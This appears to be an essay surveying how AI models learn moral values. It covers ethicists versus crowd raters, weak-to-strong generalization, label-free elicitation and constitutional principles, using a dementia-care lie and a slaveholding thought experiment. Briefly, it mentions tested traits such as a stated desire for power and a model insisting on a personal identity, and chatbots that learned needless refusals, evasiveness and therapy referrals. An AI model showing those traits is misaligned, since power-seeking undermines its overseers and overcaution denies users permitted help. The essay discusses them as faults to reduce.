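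Ethicists have a small advantage in some tests. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (Horvath and Wiegmann, 2021) discusses a large online study of five well-known biases among expert ethicists and lay people. Some of the biases affected the ethicists too, but in some cases slightly less than they affected lay people. *Philosophical expertise under the microscope* (Egler and Ross, 2018) draws on earlier experiments to argue that the expertise defence is partly right, and that philosophers have several kinds of expertise, which researchers should examine separately.

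These experiments support Hooker and Kim's suspicion that ethicists' intuitions are no more reliable than other people's, at least for quick verdicts on short, artificial cases. Ethicists could still be right more often, since two people can be equally sensitive to wording and differ in how well they judge. Some critics add that philosophers face a different task from newcomers because they already know cases such as the trolley problem. But that familiarity should have helped them resist these effects, and it apparently didn't.

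The experiments provide much less evidence about the judgments ethicists reach after investigating a case, arguing with colleagues and answering objections. The forced delay came closest to testing these, but it allowed only private reflection. A developer who pays ethicists to rate comparisons at a crowdworker's pace is probably wasting their main advantage.

### What the public thinks of ethicists' answers

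Another way to compare ethicists with the crowd is to ask people whose answers are better. For *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) wrote 12 new scenarios in which irrelevant details partly hid the moral problem. Lay people and professional philosophers answered five questions about each scenario they received, such as which features mattered morally and what further information they would want. The researchers picked each group's best answer to each scenario, and 586 members of the public compared pairs of answers without being told who had written them.

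The philosophers had no significant advantage on any of the five questions. They did best on reaching a clear moral conclusion, where they scored 0.10 higher than the lay answers. Under the formula that reward models use, their answers would be preferred in about 52.5% of comparisons. The test included answers from only nine philosophers, and choosing the best answers may have removed much of the difference between the groups. The test also measured only what members of the public could recognise as good moral reasoning.

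Language models do well in tests of this kind. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, asked 299 American adults to rate moral evaluations without knowing whether people or GPT-4 had written them. The participants rated GPT-4's evaluations more highly on almost every measure. Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025), in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, compared advice from GPT-4o with advice from The Ethicist, a column in the *New York Times*. Americans rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct.

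The word "perceived" in that title matters because a reader who rates advice as correct is reporting that it convinced her, and she may be responding to its tone, its length or its agreement with what she already believed. In the 1840s, many doctors rejected Ignaz Semmelweis's advice to wash their hands before delivering babies, and they would have rated him poorly in a survey. If moral experts exist, they too will sometimes disagree with the public, and the public's ratings will count against them when they do.

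The comparison also favours the models because OpenAI had used human preferences to train GPT-4 and GPT-4o, while the columnist had no such training. Asking people which advice they prefer therefore tests something close to what the models' training rewarded.

### Criteria written by philosophers

Some recent projects ask philosophers what good reasoning should include instead of asking them for verdicts. For *MoReBench* (2025), a test of language models' moral reasoning, Chiu, Lee and colleagues recruited 53 experts in moral philosophy, about two-thirds of them with doctorates. The experts wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 dilemmas, at least 20 for each. Each criterion has a weight from +3, for a point a good answer must include, to −3, for a serious fault. A second expert reviewed the criteria for each dilemma.

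For the daughter's request, an ethicist might give +3 for considering whether the father would want the truth, +2 for considering that he will grieve again each time he hears it, and −2 for assuming that a lie he forgets does no harm. An answer that does the first, omits the second and avoids the third would earn five of the seven available points.

Such criteria can partly avoid disagreement about the verdict. Chiu and colleagues asked experts to write good arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 dilemmas, and the two sets scored almost the same, 0.53 and 0.55 out of 1. Both sets earned only a little over half the credit, either because the ethicists disagreed about what mattered or because arguments of about 500 words were too short to cover all the criteria.

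When two experts independently judged whether models' answers met the criteria, their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.75 out of 1. This is high for moral material, but it shows only that they applied the criteria consistently, not that the criteria were right. The authors were also a narrow group, as 74% were men and 83% came from the United States, Britain or Canada. Crowds can be narrow in other ways. According to *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), many of OpenAI's annotators were from the Philippines or Bangladesh.

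*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) found that many of the experts' criteria were too specific. The experts had been told to write criteria that most good answers would meet, without tying them to one line of argument. GPT-5.4 checked 11,450 of the criteria, Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the proposed changes, and 44% of the criteria checked were rewritten. The average score of 13 models then rose from 71 to 89.

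Zhu and Lazar also asked language models to write criteria for 100 of the dilemmas. Lists by three leading models covered 84% to 89% of the content of the philosophers' lists, and those by a small model with three billion parameters covered 81%. In a separate comparison, the number of points found only in the models' lists was more than twice the number found only in the philosophers' lists. Language models did most of the judging here, and a longer list isn't necessarily better. But if the result is roughly right, developers could have a model draft the criteria and use ethicists' limited time to correct them, which is close to what Zhu and Lazar recommend.

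MoReBench also indirectly compares experts with the crowd. Its scores for 14 models had no clear relationship with the models' rankings in Chatbot Arena, which are based on public votes. This suggests that experts and the public reward different things. However, Arena votes cover every kind of request, and with so few models, only a fairly strong relationship would have been detectable.

No published study seems to have trained one reward model on ethicists' comparisons and another on crowdworkers' comparisons of the same answers. Such a study would be cheap to run but hard to interpret, because each reward model would probably score better on new judgments from its own group.

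### Which judgments to ask each group for

A large crowd can outperform an expert even if each member is less reliable. Suppose that the daughter's question has a right answer, which an ethicist finds 75% of the time and a crowdworker 60% of the time. If the crowdworkers make their mistakes independently, the majority of 11 will be right about 75% of the time, and the majority of 101 about 98%. This is an example of Condorcet's jury theorem. But if each crowdworker is right only 40% of the time, the majority of 101 will be wrong about 98% of the time. Ethicists are therefore most valuable on questions that most people get wrong, but it is also hardest to show that the ethicists are right on those questions.

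As Coyne (2026) explains in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, the choice also depends on what the raters are for. Raters may *extend* the designers' own judgments to new cases, provide *evidence*, or have *authority* to decide because they represent the public. OpenAI mostly used its InstructGPT contractors to extend its researchers' judgments, and it favored applicants who agreed with those researchers at least 75% of the time. That job requires only the ability to predict what the researchers would say, not moral expertise or a representative sample. Raters with authority should be a random or representative group, so a panel of ethicists would not be suitable.

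When raters provide evidence, Coyne argues that the choice of raters depends on whether a developer wants to learn facts or a community's views. A developer should ask a representative sample whether a song lyric is offensive, because ethicists' opinions may be unusual, but should ask people with medical knowledge whether a dose is safe. Coyne adds that people often understand the harms they face better than outsiders do, so a developer looking for possible harms needs raters with varied experience, including carers in the daughter's case.

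The evidence gives developers little reason to pay ethicists to make quick choices between two replies. A larger group of ordinary raters who see the replies in random order will probably do as well for less money. The case for using ethicists is stronger for slower work, such as checking lists of criteria, finding contradictions between verdicts and deciding which questions to ask everyone else. That case still rests mainly on Singer's argument, because nobody has shown that thoughtful lay people given the same time and instructions would do worse.

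## Whether a trained model can correct errors its raters share

Ethicists and crowdworkers often grow up in the same society and take the same things for granted. If both groups share a prejudice, a developer can't remove it by choosing one group over the other. Critics of learning from raters expect a model trained on such judgments to keep the prejudice. Defenders reply that a model can find a pattern across thousands of judgments that is more accurate than any one of them.

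### Independent and shared mistakes

Condorcet's jury theorem assumes that raters make their mistakes independently. Under that assumption, if 25 raters are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 85% of the time. If each rater is right 40% of the time, the majority is right about 15% of the time.

Mistakes are independent if knowing that one rater got a question wrong doesn't help you predict whether the next one will. Tiredness and misreading mostly cause independent mistakes, but prejudice causes shared ones, because a question that brings it out in one rater will bring it out in most of the others. Suppose each rater is right 80% of the time on two-thirds of the questions, but only 20% of the time on the remaining third, which concern a despised group. The average rater is still right 60% of the time. If mistakes were independent, the majority of 25 such raters would be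 right about 85% of the time. Instead, the majority gets nearly all the ordinary questions right and nearly all the questions about the despised group wrong, so it is right about 67% of the time, and would do no better with a million raters from the same society.

The raters' answers don't reveal an error they all share. If three raters score the badness of an act at 6, 7 and 8 out of 10, the true figure might be 7, so that their errors cancel out, or it might be 2, so that all three scores are far too high. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) makes the general point that disagreements among supervisors show how their errors differ, but not what error they have in common.

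Slavery is a good test because almost everyone now agrees that the societies that accepted it were wrong. Suppose a slave owner in an eighteenth-century slaveholding society asks a chatbot how to recover a woman who has escaped, and 90 of 100 raters prefer a reply with practical advice to one that tells him to leave her alone. The reward model would score the practical advice about 2.2 points higher. Hiring more raters from that society would make the estimate more precise but would not shrink the gap.

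### How a model could do better than its raters

Training would correct some of the raters' errors. A reward model fits similar comparisons together, so a few careless choices have little effect on its scores.

A model might also correct the raters' error by learning from their other judgments. The same people would probably condemn kidnapping, beating an innocent person and taking a child from her mother. A model trained on all these judgments might extend them to enslaved people, especially if few of the comparisons mention slavery. Whether it does depends on how easily it can learn the exception "unless the victim is enslaved". Li and Cai analyse this for a simple class of models, in which a student model inherits the supervisors' errors that it can represent and may filter out the rest. In one of their examples, the supervisors' average squared error is 5 in both of two situations, but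 the student's is 6 when it can represent the largest part of the supervisors' error and 3 when it can't. The exception for enslaved people is very simple, so a large network would probably learn it.

Making a model's judgments consistent wouldn't necessarily correct the errors its raters share. Many defenders of slavery made their views consistent by claiming that enslaved people were inferior and that the usual rules didn't apply to them. A model could remove a contradiction in its raters' judgments in the same way.

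Pretraining may offer the best chance of correcting such errors. A language model learns from critics as well as from the majority, so this one would have learned from abolitionist pamphlets and the memoirs of people who had escaped. It might be able to produce a good argument against slavery even if none of its raters accepted one. But training makes the answers that raters prefer more likely, and these raters would prefer answers that help the owner. A user who asked for the critics' arguments might still get them.

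### Students that outperform their teachers

The best-known evidence that a model can do better than its supervisor comes from OpenAI. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, wanted to know how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. As a stand-in, they had small language models label examples and trained much larger models to imitate the labels. They measured success as

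gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

where each term is a model's accuracy, and the ceiling is what the large model achieves when it trains on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the student scores 75%, the student has recovered half the gap.

On 22 sets of language tasks, some of them about ethics, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its supervisor was about as capable as GPT-2. Burns and colleagues then added a training term that rewarded the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the labels. This raised the figure to nearly 80%. Larger students also copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes.

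The results were much worse for the task closest to RLHF, predicting the comparisons OpenAI had used to train ChatGPT's reward models. Students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap. Because human raters' comparisons also served as the correct answers in that task, even a perfect score would not have shown that a student could correct the raters' errors.

Burns and colleagues also warn that models may copy human errors more easily than the errors of a small model. Predicting pretraining text rarely requires a language model to learn how GPT-2 gets things wrong, but that text contains a great deal of human prejudice. If raters share one of those prejudices, a few hundred comparisons might be enough to train the model to reproduce it.

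Later research separates random errors from systematic ones. According to *Residual-as-Teacher* (2026), a student that learns from a teacher's outputs can do better than one that learns from the original data, because the teacher has already removed some of the random errors. But if the teacher is systematically wrong, the student can inherit its errors however much data it has. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) analyses a mathematical model of learning in which the student can filter out much of the teacher's noise, but gaps in what the teacher can represent limit the student's performance.

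In *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) studied a bias that affects one group more than another. For example, a teacher that has mostly seen cows in pastures and camels in deserts may misjudge a cow in a desert. In their theory, a student with enough data always outperforms such a teacher if unusual cases are equally common in the data each learns from. The improvement tends to shrink as those proportions differ more, and it can vanish. In their experiments, retraining the student on the examples it was most confident about helped considerably.

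This is encouraging when raters have little experience of some group. But the teacher in this theory learned from labels that were equally accurate for both groups, and its only problem was that it had too few examples of the unusual cases. The slaveholders' neighbours had seen many enslaved people and still misjudged how to treat them.

### Moral judgments without labels

A developer who distrusts raters could try to do without their labels. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, developed a method called Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), in which a pretrained model labels its own training examples. The method looks for a set of labels with a high value of

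α × (sum of the labels' log probabilities) − (number of contradictions)

The model gives each label a probability based on all the other examples and their labels, so labels that follow a common pattern score well. Calling A better than B and also B better than A is a contradiction. The weight α balances the two parts. The search starts with a few random labels, then adds or changes one at a time and repairs any contradictions. It keeps every change that raises the total and occasionally keeps one that doesn't, but less often as it goes on.

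ICM outperformed training on crowd labels at judging which of two answers was more helpful and harmless. However, each crowd label used for training came from one person, while the correct answers for the test were decided by a majority vote of four people. ICM may therefore have succeeded by avoiding individual raters' random errors, without correcting any error they shared.

Wen and colleagues also tested ICM on an arbitrary preference for poems that mention the sun. It did no better than guessing, because nothing in the model's training connected good poems with the sun. A moral truth that almost nobody had written down would probably be just as hard to find. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) explains that such methods depend heavily on pretraining because they choose the set of labels that is most probable under the pretrained model. If most of the text a model learned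 from defended slavery, the labels chosen this way might also treat slavery as acceptable.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) applied ICM to moral judgments with four openly available models. On 2,024 items from the Norm Bank, the collection Delphi learned from, ICM's labels were at least 81% accurate for every model. Models trained on these labels did about as well as models trained on human labels. On everyday situations from another collection, ETHICS, one model's accuracy rose from 67% to 96%.

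"Accurate" here means that a label matched the crowd's. ETHICS also excluded ambiguous items and kept those on which annotators strongly agreed, for example by four to one. A model that corrected a mistake shared by nearly all the annotators would have scored lower for it.

Alizadeh and colleagues' remaining test is more informative because its standard came from outside the crowd. They used the Delphi team's statements about human rights and counted how often a model denied a right to some group. The pretrained models failed on 11.97% of the statements, chatbot versions of the same models on 9.85%, and ICM's labels on 4.1%. So the models could treat groups more equally than their usual answers suggested, without anyone having to label examples.

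It is harder to tell whether ICM corrected any of the raters' errors, because Alizadeh and colleagues didn't run this test on models trained with human moral labels. Delphi, which did learn from such labels, had failed on only 1.3% of the statements, though it was a different model. The test also suits a method that rewards consistency, because it applies the same rights to many groups. Once a model has accepted a right for most groups, the coherent answer is to accept it for the rest. If a society had always denied that right to one group, however, the coherent answer might be to keep denying it.

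In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested several label-free methods, replacing ICM with a procedure that needs less compute. When the task was to judge whether political statements were factually correct, almost every method sorted the statements more by political leaning than by accuracy. The methods were also about as confident about political opinions as about solutions to maths problems. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures could go unnoticed, because people are most likely to use these methods when they have no correct labels to check against.

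### Errors that all humans might share

A developer could counter a local prejudice by hiring raters from many societies, but that wouldn't help with an error common to all humans. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, examine an argument that evolution has given us such errors:

1. Natural selection did much to shape people's values.
2. Natural selection doesn't track moral truth.
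3. Therefore, people's values are unjustified.

They compare this to learning that someone gave you a pill to make you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia. The belief might still be true by luck, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. If the argument works, agreement among raters from every country is weak evidence that they are right, because their beliefs all come from the same unreliable source.

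Some versions target only certain values. For example, Dale and Saad cite the philosopher François Jaquet, who argues that people rank humans above other animals because of evolved tribal tendencies. Others target every moral value and would leave a developer with nothing to aim for, since even the instruction to follow the true moral theory depends on a judgment about what AI systems ought to do.

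One reply is that the argument proves too much, because it would also undermine many beliefs outside ethics. Another is that people may do better to reject the argument than to give up most of what they believe. Constructivists, who think that moral facts depend on people's attitudes, can also say that evolution shaped the facts along with the attitudes. Nobody worries that evolution has given us false beliefs about etiquette, for example, because our attitudes settle what good manners are. Dale and Saad doubt that constructivism removes the problem. Evolution may have influenced people's belief in constructivism too, and a constructivist who wants to allow for moral progress must admit that people can be mistaken.

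The first two replies work best against the sweeping versions. An argument against one prejudice can rely on people's other values, as arguments against slavery did. But learning that a value evolved doesn't show that it is wrong. The daughter's special concern for her father probably evolved too, and Dale and Saad warn that an AI system trained to discard tribal attitudes might also discard reasonable beliefs about the importance of friends and family.

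They doubt that ordinary RLHF would teach a model to handle such arguments, since most adults have never learned to either. They would rather have AI systems change their values too little than too much. A powerful system that adopts a terrible new value could do permanent damage, but if it misses an improvement, its overseers can correct it later. This caution makes sense for a system that could endanger everyone, but it relies on overseers who can recognise the mistake. In a slaveholding society, enslaved people would suffer while they waited for the system's overseers to recognise it.

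Dale and Saad propose a parliament of AI models with different moral outlooks, which could act only if most or all of them agreed. As a small test, they suggest giving three copies of GPT-4 different moral views and then showing them invented evidence that evolution explains why people think early death is bad. The copies would vote on whether to kill a hypothetical person in return for a slightly larger budget, and the parliament would pass the test if at least one voted no. But three copies of one model share nearly all their training, so they may make many of the same mistakes. Dale and Saad also suggest using models with different designs and training data, which should make shared mistakes less likely.

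### Telling correction from drift

When a model's verdicts differ from its raters', it may have corrected an error or made a new one. Either way, it becomes less accurate at predicting their choices. Li and Cai describe two situations in which all the unlabelled data are identical, but a student improves on its supervisor in one and does worse in the other. No procedure can reliably distinguish the two without some trustworthy labels. Nobody can supply moral labels that everyone trusts, but researchers can use questions whose answers are no longer seriously disputed.

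Some of these questions come from history. *Text-based inference of moral sentiment change* (2020) describes a way to trace changing attitudes, such as those towards slavery, through texts from different periods. In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained two models for each century from the thirteenth to the twenty-first, using text from that century. One of their tests measures how well a method that learns from people's values up to a given time can predict later values.

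That test counts closeness to later values as progress, although values can also get worse. A model could have accurately predicted the Pennsylvania convention's decision to deny Black men the vote, but that decision was an injustice. The historical models also started as versions of Llama 3, which had already been trained on modern text. If one of the models of an earlier period condemned slavery, it might be repeating what Llama had learned from twentieth-century text.

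In a stricter test, researchers would train a model from scratch on text written before, say, 1750, fit it to judgments typical of the time, and ask it about slavery. If the model condemned slavery, they could repeat the training without the writings of slavery's critics to see whether it still did. Too little text may survive to train a capable model this way.

Researchers could run an easier test by planting an error in modern data. They could take comparisons with undisputed answers, reverse every one that concerns left-handed people, and check whether the trained model restores the original verdicts. As a control, they could reverse the same number of comparisons at random. If the model restores the original verdicts only after the random reversals, it can remove noise but not a shared error. Since modern text contains little hostility to left-handed people, they should repeat the test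 with a group that much of the text disparages.

They should also count how often the model overturns correct verdicts. If it overturns those about as often as it does the planted errors, it is drifting.

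## Whether added principles supply the missing justification

A developer who doubts that training will correct a prejudice her raters share could write a principle against it. In the slaveholding society, she might give the slave owner's chatbot the rule "Never help anyone harm an innocent person", which seems to forbid advice on recovering the woman who escaped. But she grew up in the same society as the raters, so she may be more likely to write "Respect people's property". An AI judge that applies her rule against harm will have learned from that society's books who counts as a person. The practical advice scores about 2.2 points higher based on the raters' comparisons, so a 2-point penalty for breaking the rule wouldn't change which reply wins. If no principle covers the request, the comparisons alone determine the winner.

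The example raises four questions about any method that adds principles to a learned reward:

- Who chose the principles, and why?
- Who interprets their terms?
- Who sets their weight against the learned reward?
- What decides when they are silent?

A principle is a normative claim, so a developer who adds one supplies the kind of premise needed to bridge Hume's gap. But if facts about what people say or prefer determine the principle's content, it may do little more than restate those facts.

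### Learned norms and learned facts

Arnold and colleagues proposed a hybrid in which explicit legal, ethical and moral principles limit what a machine learns from watching people. Their main reason was accountability. A system that has only learned to imitate behaviour contains no rule that people can find and change when it makes a mistake.

Kim and colleagues largely agree, but they ask what the machine still learns within those limits. It might learn norms, such as when a comforting lie is acceptable, but it would then be inferring them from what people do or prefer, which again derives an "ought" from an "is". Or it might learn only facts, such as whether the father will remember the story, and no "ought" follows from facts alone.

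The point about facts does not undermine a hybrid, because the principles can supply the "ought", as they do in Kim and colleagues' own method. The point about norms is more serious, because a chatbot trained with RLHF learns many norms from comparisons, and no list of principles covers them all. A developer could reply with a principle that delegates some decisions, such as "On matters of style, give people what they prefer." The learned norms would then rest on a normative premise that she can defend. But a principle that delegated the question of when relatives may lie to people with dementia would be much harder to defend.

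### Who chose the principles

Anthropic's researchers chose the principles for the first version of Constitutional AI. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) instead asked 1,002 American adults, who proposed 1,127 statements about how a chatbot should behave and voted on one another's suggestions. A statistical method sorted the participants into two groups with different opinions. Each statement's score was the product of the two groups' agreement rates, so a statement that either group strongly opposed could not score well.

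The researchers still had to make many choices. They left out people who were unfamiliar with generative AI, cut the statements to 275 by removing duplicates and unsuitable ones, and reworded those that passed as instructions for an AI judge. They set the passing score at 0.723 because this gave the public's constitution 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's own. A statement that 90% of one group and 80% of the other accepted would have scored 0.72 and narrowly failed.

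"The AI should be respectful" is a normative claim, but it entered the constitution because enough people agreed with it. Justifying why the chatbot ought to obey it requires a further premise that may be true but isn't one of the 95 ideas, for example that a fair vote gives people reason to accept the result.

Principles can also come straight from raters' comparisons, the reverse of the usual process. In *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024), a language model takes two answers and the rater's choice, then proposes principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". The method merges similar proposals, tests how well each one predicts the choices in the dataset, and keeps the best.

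Findeis and colleagues also reversed every choice in a set of human comparisons, and the method still found principles to fit them. Given a constitution made of these principles, GPT-4o agreed with 66% of reversed choices it had not seen, compared with 27% without it. Even for the original choices, some constitutions included a principle favoring wordy or redundant answers, which few people would propose as a standard. Findeis and colleagues add that several constitutions may explain the same data equally well, and that a principle may predict a rater's choices without being the one she used.

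A principle of this kind summarizes the data in the form of a command. A developer who concludes that the principle is right is making her own normative claim. But if she adopts it only because it fits the comparisons, she adds no justification beyond what the reward model already had.

### Who interprets them

In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) tested how much a constitution can leave to interpretation. They had an AI judge compare answers and trained reward models on its choices. For one reward model, the judge applied principles against five specific traits, such as a stated desire for power. For another, it applied nine versions of a single idea, roughly "do what's best for humanity".

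The general principle worked almost as well as the specific ones for most traits. The exception was insisting on a personal identity, where its reward model scored the harmless answer higher only about 60% of the time. That model was better at detecting ordinary harmful answers than one trained on people's comparisons of helpfulness and harmlessness. The specific principles gave finer control over particular harms.

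The judge in this experiment was not fine-tuned on human comparisons, so its interpretation of what is best for humanity came mostly from ordinary text. Kundu and colleagues call this a "potentially huge problem", because the interpretation will depend on culture and probably on language and era. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) adds that the interpretation may favour perspectives common in the training text, in ways that are hard to notice before release. A judge trained on eighteenth-century books might rate slavery as best for humanity, because defenders of slavery often claimed that it benefited everyone.

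Longer documents also need interpretation. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave three leading models all of OpenAI's Model Spec, its published guidelines for how its models should behave, and asked whether particular answers complied. Any two of the models agreed about 70% of the time, and agreement among all three, corrected for chance, was 0.42 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Much of the disagreement came from different readings of the principles. The researchers had designed the test scenarios to set values against each other. In one, a user wants a paragraph that promises a company's board a 50% saving on IT costs, with no caveats. The models would probably agree more often on everyday requests.

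*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) borrows two remedies from American law. The first gives the AI judge instructions on how to read a rule, like the conventions courts follow. The second redrafts the rule repeatedly to make it less ambiguous. Both showed some promise in early tests. But judges can agree with one another and still be wrong, for example if they all take the same narrow view of who counts as a person.

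Learning a word's meaning from how people use it doesn't always reopen the is-ought gap. Children learn what "cruel" means by hearing others use it, and can later use the word to criticise the people who taught them. But usage also contains mistakes about which acts are cruel. If a society never calls its treatment of enslaved people cruel, a model trained on that society's usage has to learn what the word means without learning to exclude that treatment.

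### Weights and silences

Lists of principles often include no rule for which one takes priority in a conflict. Huang and colleagues, for example, added each of the public's principles independently and left the trade-offs to the model.

In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) studied who makes these trade-offs in comparison data, including the data behind Anthropic's early assistant. They measured which principle raters favoured when two principles supported different answers, and concluded that raters had too much freedom and often used it arbitrarily. Reward models trained on the comparisons could closely reproduce the raters' priorities. As *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) points out, if raters repeatedly choose helpfulness over a competing principle, helpfulness has the higher priority in practice, even if the official list doesn't say so.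 Each principle may be well justified, but their ranking then only reflects what the raters chose.

Developers also set weights for practical reasons. Kundu and colleagues trained one reward model on 97,706 of the AI judge's comparisons and an equal number of human comparisons about helpfulness. Without the human comparisons, the chatbot became evasive. That is a good reason to include them, but it doesn't show that equal numbers give the right moral balance.

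Spizzirri thinks there may be no correct weights to find. He follows the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who argued that values such as liberty and equality often have no common measure. On this view, an instruction to be helpful and harmless doesn't settle what to do when the two conflict. Even if Berlin was right, some resolutions are clearly worse than others. A chatbot shouldn't hide signs of a treatable cancer to spare someone brief distress, and we can see that without a common scale for honesty and kindness. In a close case such as the daughter's, though, a developer who picks a weight is making a choice and can't claim to have measured the correct one.

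When the principles don't determine how a model should answer a request, its answer depends on the rest of its training. Zhang and colleagues found that where guidelines were ambiguous, Anthropic's models tended to prioritize ethical responsibility, Google's emotional depth, and OpenAI's and xAI's efficiency. The daughter might therefore get different advice from different companies' chatbots, even if none broke a written principle.

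Some of this silence is deliberate. According to *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), Anthropic's 2026 constitution contrasts predictable rules, which can lead to bad results when a model follows them rigidly, with judgment, which can adapt to new situations. Judgment probably suits the daughter's request better than a flat ban on falsehoods. But a model learns its judgment, so the more a constitution relies on judgment, the more the justification depends on what the model learned from.

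### Whether changing the principles changes the behaviour

A written principle can justify a chatbot's behaviour only if it affects that behaviour. Huang and colleagues provide good evidence of an effect, because they trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The model with the public's constitution showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test, and the two did about equally well on language and maths. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the model with the public's constitution explained why scientists accept that the landing was real, which fits the public's emphasis on objectivity. The other model refused to answer. But the researchers chose some prompts to bring out such differences, and they had no direct measure of how well either model followed its constitution.

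*MedConstBench* (2026) tested ten models on medical ethics under four constitutions and scored their answers on beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy and justice. Autonomy and justice scores changed the most, while beneficence scores barely changed, probably because they were already near the maximum. No constitution improved all four scores.

A model's earlier training can also keep it from applying a principle. When Findeis and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the constitutions for the reversed choices, it did no better than chance, although GPT-4o could use them. GPT-3.5 had apparently learned ordinary preferences too well to judge by the opposite ones. Both models are now old, and current ones probably follow unfamiliar instructions better.

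*Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) describes a way to train this ability directly. The model learns to reason about whether its answer fits whatever constitution a developer supplies, including principles that were not part of its training. The paper reports that the model conforms to such principles and that hostile constitutions don't undo its safety training. This combination is useful, but it means that some standards take priority over the constitution. Without them, the model would help the slave owner if his principles required it. These standards come from elsewhere in the model's training, and they need a justification too.

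### Reflective equilibrium

Rawls's *reflective equilibrium*, which he named in his 1971 book *A Theory of Justice*, offers an alternative to using the principles to justify the learned judgments or the judgments to justify the principles. When a principle conflicts with a judgment about a particular case, a person revises whichever seems less credible, so neither is the foundation for the other.

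Suppose the daughter's developer starts with a principle against writing falsehoods for one person to tell another. This principle conflicts with the carers' judgment that the shopping story is acceptable. The developer might add an exception for lies that spare someone grief he would not be able to remember. She then notices that a care home could use the exception to keep its residents quiet. She might narrow the exception, or decide that the carers were wrong to accept the story when an invitation to talk would have worked as well.

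This is the best defence of the hybrid, because it lets principles and judgments correct each other without requiring either to be certain. It also avoids an endless demand for deeper justifications. *Justice After Identity* (2026) takes a similar view, treating people's preferences as evidence but not as the final standard.

*Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (2025) argues that developers' techniques already resemble wide reflective equilibrium, in which people test their principles and judgments against each other and against background theories, such as accounts of human nature. The paper compares a chatbot's answers to judgments about cases, its learned policy to moral principles, and its constitution to background theories. Testers look for conflicts among these by trying to provoke bad behaviour, and further training reduces the conflicts.

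The comparison leaves out a difference in where a person and a developer start. When the daughter reflects on what to tell her father, she starts from judgments she accepts, such as "It would be wrong to deceive him about money." Those are already normative premises, so she does not have to derive a normative conclusion from facts alone. The developer starts from the fact that raters made certain judgments. The developer has normative premises only once she, or someone else with a say in the matter, has considered and accepted those judgments.

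People may also reach different equilibria. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* lists several attempts to model the process mathematically, including simulations of when a group's members converge. If carers and the other raters each reach a consistent view but the views differ, reflective equilibrium alone doesn't determine which one the chatbot should follow.

### Who revises what, and when

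Current training mostly makes corrections in only one direction. If a principle in Constitutional AI rules out an answer that nearly everyone would consider right, training makes that answer rarer and leaves the principle unchanged. Inverse Constitutional AI works in the opposite direction and derives its principles from the comparisons, so those principles can't be used to show that a comparison was a mistake.

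Developers do make revisions in both directions, but between training runs. For example, Anthropic's researchers changed their mix of data to reduce needless referrals to therapy, and companies rewrite their constitutions. In these cases, a few employees compared the principles with the model's behaviour and decided which to change. Any equilibrium they reached was their own, because the raters had no comparable chance to reconsider their choices or object to the principles.

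A developer could give them that chance by showing the carers the principle against falsehoods, showing the other raters the carers' reasons, and letting everyone change their choices or propose exceptions. She would then retrain the chatbot, test it on new cases and repeat the process. If every round changed the comparisons but never the principles, the principles would be the foundation after all.

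*Living constitutions* (2026) proposes continual revision on a larger scale. Its process marks each provision as settled, contested or underdetermined, and keeps a record of positions the document did not adopt. If a provision on comforting lies were contested, the carers' argument would still be available at the next revision. The evidence so far comes from simulations that test whether the process remains stable when some participants act in bad faith. Nobody has yet tested the process through repeated training.

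How often values need revising depends on the system. Spizzirri accepts that fixed values are often adequate for a limited tool under outside supervision, but not for an autonomous system that changes the conditions it was designed for. In his example, an assistant must obtain users' consent, which its developers define as explicit approval. Users who have grown attached to the assistant may approve things they would otherwise have refused. The assistant still satisfies the written principle, but its developers must notice that explicit approval no longer captures what they meant by consent.

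### Which objections the hybrid answers

The hybrid answers the objection that RLHF has no normative premise, provided that developers state their principles and accept them for reasons other than their fit with the data. It partly answers the objection that a model can only repeat its raters' mistakes. OpenAI's rule scores, for example, reduced the needless refusals that the model had learned from human comparisons. But a principle can correct a shared prejudice only if its author does not share the prejudice, the judge interprets the principle correctly, and the principle has enough weight.

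Added principles also partly meet Arnold and colleagues' demand for accountability, but being able to read a principle helps only if that principle determined the chatbot's answer.

Adding principles changes whose judgment about the system's values must be justified, from the raters' to that of the people who choose, interpret and rank the principles. If the chatbot refuses to write the shopping story, the company can cite its rule against falsehoods. It must still explain to the daughter why the rule should cover a lie that her father will have forgotten by evening, and why the rule should outweigh his grief.
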